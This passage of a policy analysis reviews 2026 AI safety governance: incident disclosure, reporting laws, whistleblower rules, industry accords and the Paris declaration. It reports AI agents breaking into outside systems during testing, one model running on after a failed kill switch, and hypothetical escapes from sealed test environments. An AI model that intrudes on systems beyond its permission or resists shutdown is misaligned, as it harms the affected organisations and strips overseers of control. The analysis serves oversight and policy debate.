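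The Hugging Face breach came to light much faster. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own models had probably been responsible. Hugging Face had noticed the attack itself, so the news didn't depend on OpenAI. The breach also led to the OpenAI review that uncovered the Australian one.

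Other companies' incidents took months to emerge. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, according to The Insider's *OpenAI's AI agent hacked the portal of Australia's Medicare health system*. The article counts Google as at least the fourth large developer to admit such a case, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI is now checking tests as far back as November 2025, so more incidents may emerge.

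These disclosures are a poor guide to which company is safest. Suppose one developer has ten incidents, examines all its records and publishes everything it finds. Another has forty, examines a tenth of its records and publishes half of what it finds. The public would hear of ten incidents at the careful company and roughly two at the careless one. A campaign that relied on the published numbers would target the careful company, and companies would learn to avoid examining their records.

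### Who must report, and who may speak?

A duty to report can partly correct this, depending on what it covers. Three laws now apply to frontier developers or soon will.

| Law | In force | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | The state government | 72 hours |
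| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines possible a year later | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No undue delay. A voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. It covers model theft or loss of control that kills or injures somebody, harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage), and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. On a plain reading, the intrusion into the Medicare portal would probably not count, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The law therefore excludes many of the near misses that make NASA's system useful. The reports are also exempt from public records requests, though from 2027 the state must publish an anonymous yearly summary.

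Australia had no equivalent law in 2026. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of breaches. Information Age expects the affair to strengthen the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers.

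Reporting laws depend on a company admitting what it knows, so employees are an important check. At Peach Bottom, the NRC learned about the sleeping operators from contract engineers. In 1978 Congress gave legal protection to nuclear workers who report safety problems, and in 2000 it did the same for airline workers. AI employees have had less protection. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. Ordinary American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a crime or a broken rule, so they do little for employees who report a danger that no rule covers yet.

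SB 53 fills some of this gap. It bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may have to rely on more general law. The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. In the US, Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal whistleblower law for AI in May 2025.

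### When disclosure has to come first

When a hazard is kept secret, outsiders cannot judge a safety agreement, because they do not know how much harm is possible, what companies could do about it, or whether the agreed measures are working. While the update to WASH-740 was unpublished, the AEC and the reactor companies could agree on safety measures, but nobody else could tell whether those measures were strong enough. Campaigners would also have had to guess at the danger to make detailed demands.

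Hiding a remedy does less damage, since people can still see the burned houses. Campaigners can demand protection in general terms and ask the government to find out what is possible, as McGuire and Moakley did. Both campaigners and any regulator negotiating with the industry would be unwise to commit to a particular design or number until someone independent has tested the industry's claims.

Keeping people's identities confidential works with either order. NASA publishes mistakes without revealing who made them, so campaigners and engineers can read the same account. Keeping the contents of reports confidential is riskier. It can work if a regulator with real powers can see everything, as the NRC could with INPO's reports, but outsiders then need some other evidence that the regulator is using those powers.

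The hazard from frontier AI in 2026 is partly hidden, because developers run their most capable models internally before anyone else can examine them, and some didn't know for months what those models had done. An agreement on safe testing, or a campaign for a particular limit, would be based only on the incidents that companies happened to find and admit. A duty to search for incidents and report them should therefore come before both. Like the right-to-know law for the chemical industry, this duty needs little technical agreement, but it needs political pressure because companies rarely volunteer to publish their own failures.

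Publishing everything immediately would be a mistake. A full account of how a model broke into a government system could help criminals copy the attack before the owner repairs the system. The owner and a regulator can receive the details at once, and the public can receive a plain description as soon as the repair is done. On that schedule, Australians might have read about the Medicare portal in August.

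## In what order have AI safety standards been made?

Frontier developers have usually made voluntary promises soon after a burst of public alarm, and legislatures have later made parts of those promises binding. Europe, the main exception, passed a law first and then had experts write the details. In 2026, accidents added to the alarm and new promises came faster, but developers still haven't agreed on what test result should stop them from releasing a model.

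### From an open letter to a European code

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No laboratory paused, but in July seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and good practice.

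Pressure came first that year, although some technical work already existed. OpenAI had let an outside group test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before releasing the model.

The standards agreed at the Seoul summit of May 2024 began with technical work. Anthropic had published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written similar ones. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies and to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

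In California, campaigners acted first with a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not they were used for something risky. He asked a group of academics for advice, and on 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which adopted much of it. The new law requires developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require audits or set a limit on risk.

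The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Its code of practice for general-purpose models followed in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who checks | What happens on failure | Outsiders' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | The companies, in talks with the White House | No designated checker | No specific penalty | Some independent experts test models |
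| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company | The company, with outside evaluation where it sees fit | No legal penalty | Optional advice on risk levels |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Each company, on subjects the law lists | The state's attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Campaign groups backed the bill |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Independent experts whom the Commission chose | The European AI Office, plus outside evaluators in many cases | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Hundreds of companies, academics and campaign groups commented on drafts |

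### A weaker promise and a voluntary review

Anthropic's policy had gone further than its competitors' by promising to pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough. The company dropped that promise in a rewritten policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No law or agreement had put the same duty on its rivals, so Anthropic was much like a railway that fitted safe couplers when others didn't. It would have borne all the losses from a pause while other companies went on building similar models. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports, which help outsiders see what the company is doing but don't oblige it to stop.

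The government acted next, responding more to a model's abilities than to a campaign. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos, its model with powerful hacking skills, to a small group of trusted organisations. In June President Trump set up a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before their public release, apparently because of such cyber risks, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

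The final order gave companies easier terms than an earlier draft, requesting government access a month before publication instead of 90 days, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final order, according to Fortune (2026). EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists reducing burdensome regulation among the order's goals.

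Early access only helps if the government has people who can use it. Chris Fall, the director of the federal centre that tests frontier models, resigned in July after three months in the job, which left the centre without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI in July. Employees of AI companies wrote an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei gave his September essay almost the same name, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The employees' letter is hard to class as either industry agreement or public campaigning, because they work inside the industry but put public pressure on its leaders by publishing the letter.

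*AI Round-Up* (2026), by the London law firm Fladgate, summarises Amodei's proposal. He wanted outside evaluators with permanent access to AI companies, common safety standards among the leading labs, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. His reasons included the Hugging Face breach, the harm that swarms of misaligned agents might do, and early signs of AI that improves itself. Musk suggested that competing labs test one another's models before release. This would resemble INPO's inspections, except that the labs are direct rivals.

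The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei published his essay. The essay was the best-known public call for such talks, but the private talks came first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. The talks may have followed the breach in July, so they don't show that the companies would have cooperated in a year without such an incident.

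On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the tentative name and three planned tasks:

- setting standards for tests before a model's release
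- setting standards for reporting safety incidents
- certifying outside auditors.

The companies had first wanted a federally supervised body. A draft executive order would have provided for one, but it did not win enough support within the administration.

That failure matters because the Authority's model is FINRA, which works under the SEC's supervision. Without a supervisor, the Authority would look more like Responsible Care, although it would certify outside auditors from the start. But if the companies that need audits control the body that certifies auditors, a strict auditor may struggle to stay in business. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) points out that it is still unclear who would choose the watchdogs.

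By early December 2026, none of the three companies had announced the Authority's launch and no established news outlet had confirmed it, although some news aggregators claimed it had happened. The founders also hadn't explained what would happen to a developer that broke the Authority's standards or declined to join.

### Twenty groups ask the Senate for a law

On 16 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed its plans, twenty organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation posted the letter on its website (ARI (2026)). The signatories include Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Public Citizen, which had sued over INPO's confidential reports decades earlier. Five individuals also signed, including the New York assemblyman Alex Bores.

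The groups made three main requests. They wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding, enforceable standards. They asked for compulsory, independent audits of models, including before companies deploy them internally. And they wanted Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed, so that a weak federal law wouldn't replace strong state ones. They called recent voluntary promises a step forward, but said they go "only as far as tech companies will allow".

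The letter proposes no test and no level of acceptable risk. That isn't necessarily a weakness, since the American car safety law of 1966 also left the numbers to an agency. But that law set a deadline, which the letter doesn't ask for. Without one, the Senate could accept all three requests and developers could still have years to argue about the details.

State legislators have worked on the narrower problem of overseeing auditors. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private bodies that certify AI developers. A certified developer could use its certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. That would give companies a reason to seek certification, though the certifiers would depend on those companies for their income. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state and give the public a way to report misconduct.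 Illinois's SB 315 also deals with audits. If the Standards Authority launches, a state register of auditors would be a useful check on it, because people outside the industry could complain about auditors the industry had certified.

### The White House accord

Thirteen days after the groups wrote to the Senate, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Fladgate, Trump and the Speaker of the House had called a meeting with the labs because OpenAI canceled a model over safety concerns. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

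The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a partisan outlet, quotes the text at length. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
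3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The second and third layers both test whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If it designs a monitor to record intrusions but not to stop them, an auditor could watch a model break into a hospital's computers, find the intrusion correctly recorded and report that the monitor works. An auditor could find the monitor too weak only if someone had already set a minimum standard for it.

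Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no government-appointed auditor and sets no single way to test models. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practice. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no agency or court can enforce it, though the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

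Campaign groups had no formal role in any of this. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, and report within 120 days. Going by Crowell & Moring's dates, the consultation would run for months after the companies had settled their terms with the president.

The accord gained its first deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the six companies. CNA (2026) quotes the White House's statement.

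| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The order is odd, though, since auditors will start up to a month before the companies have to produce minimum standards to audit against. Board committees may also review compliance with rules that are only days old. If a company misses a date, no agency can write its controls for it, the way the ICC could have set the coupler height for the railways.

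### The Paris declaration

Governments outside the United States were working on their own texts. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported. France didn't sign. President Emmanuel Macron held his own meeting on 9 November, which produced the Paris declaration.

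The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), names six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but left out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration remains open to new signatures. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary took part in the discussion.

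Outsiders played a larger part in Paris than in Washington. The four on the Canadian list are the French foreign policy institute Ifri, AI Safety Connect, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero, and SaferAI. All are expert bodies, so their support is better evidence of what specialists think than of what the public thinks.

On paper, the declaration also gives governments more authority than the accord does. Signatories commit to comply with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. The word "recognized" lets a government adopt a standard that someone else wrote, including one from the planned Standards Authority. Much would then depend on whether the government had enough experts to reject a weak standard, as the American offshore oil regulator did not.

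The signatories made several promises in response to recent failures. Developers will build ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels. The signatories will publish their non-sensitive test results in a common format so that outsiders can compare models.

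Other passages leave companies a lot of room. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. The signatories see value in agreeing how to classify incidents and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The official copies also differ by one word of emphasis. The Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy doesn't.

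CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked a means of enforcement. Global News quotes Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, who did not object to the text but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

On 4 December, King Charles presented a much vaguer text, the Dumfries House Principles, to executives at Buckingham Palace. The Ditchley Foundation published the principles, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026). One principle is that developers and the businesses that use their models should share a "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles aren't meant to shape a future regulatory system.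 The British government hopes to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to build a coalition of countries that will regulate AI.

An inspector could check little of the Paris declaration and probably none of the Dumfries principles. Some parts of the accord can be checked, but most of them concern whether a company has set up a team or hired somebody, which shows little about how safe its models are.

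| 2026 proposal or agreement | Who would write the standard | Who would check | What would happen on failure | Outsiders' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority (planned) | The Authority, which three developers are founding | Auditors it certifies | Not yet decided publicly | None announced |
| Letter to the Senate | The government | Independent auditors | Legal enforcement | Twenty groups proposed it |
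| White House accord | Each company, with shared best practices | Company staff, a hired auditor and a board committee | The company fixes the fault, with no legal penalty | None in writing it |
| Paris declaration | National authorities, or others whose work they recognise | Those authorities and independent evaluators | No penalty in the text | Four expert bodies signed |

### Did alarm or earlier technical work produce the agreements?

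The timing suggests that alarm over the summer's incidents led to the accord. Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July, and the accord followed 75 days later. Amodei and the groups that wrote to the Senate both cited the summer's incidents, and the accord's promise that models won't hack other systems seems to be a direct response to them. Developers already knew most of what they needed to make these promises in February, when Anthropic was weakening its policy. By September the same companies were promising outside auditors, and their technical knowledge hadn't improved enough in seven months to explain the change.

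However, incidents can frighten executives without public pressure. Fladgate cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds. The people running those investigations knew more about the danger than protesters did. The early private talks about a standards body also fit this explanation. Public pressure probably mattered more for the accord, because politicians had called the meeting and a Senate bill was possible.

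Earlier technical work explains what the standards contain better than it explains when they were made. The 2023 White House commitments included outside testing, and companies had been writing their own risk policies since then. SB 53 and the EU code already covered incident reports. The Paris signatories say they are "building on existing frameworks" and credit the Seoul commitments by name. If the companies had needed to invent all this in September, they could hardly have signed anything useful by the end of the month. The 2010 American offshore oil rule also came quickly because an industry document already existed.

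But that document became compulsory, while the AI companies' terms stayed voluntary. The accord may therefore have been an attempt to forestall regulation. The signatories offered to police themselves just as campaigners were asking for a law. But several of the same companies had asked for federal oversight of the Standards Authority, which a company trying to avoid regulation would be less likely to do. The administration's dislike of regulation may explain the result better than the companies' tactics do.

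### What test result should stop a release?

Companies can agree on a test and still disagree about what to do with its result. Suppose two companies follow the same testing standard. Each runs a model 1,000 times in the same sealed environment, and each model gets out three times. One company then releases its model with closer monitoring, while the other retrains its model and tests it again.

A shared limit would also need a rule for how much testing is enough. To be 95% confident that a model escapes less than once in 1,000 runs, a developer needs about 3,000 runs without an escape, and those runs have to resemble real use. Even that limit might be far too loose, because OpenAI does billions of test and training runs, and a model that escaped once in a million runs would escape about 1,000 times in every billion.

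Developers have come closest to a common limit in Seoul and Brussels. The Seoul signatories promised not to go ahead with a model if they couldn't keep its risk below an intolerable level. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU code must state in advance what risk they will accept, and the European AI Office can question their reasoning. But each company still writes its own limit, and Anthropic's change in February shows how easily a company can revise its limit when its rivals have made no equivalent promise.

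The accord and the Paris declaration contain no such limit. OpenAI used its own judgement when it cancelled its model in September, and another signatory with the same test results could have released its model without breaking either text. The minimum standards due on 31 January 2027 could set a limit, but the White House calls them "internal" standards, so each of the six companies could write a different one.
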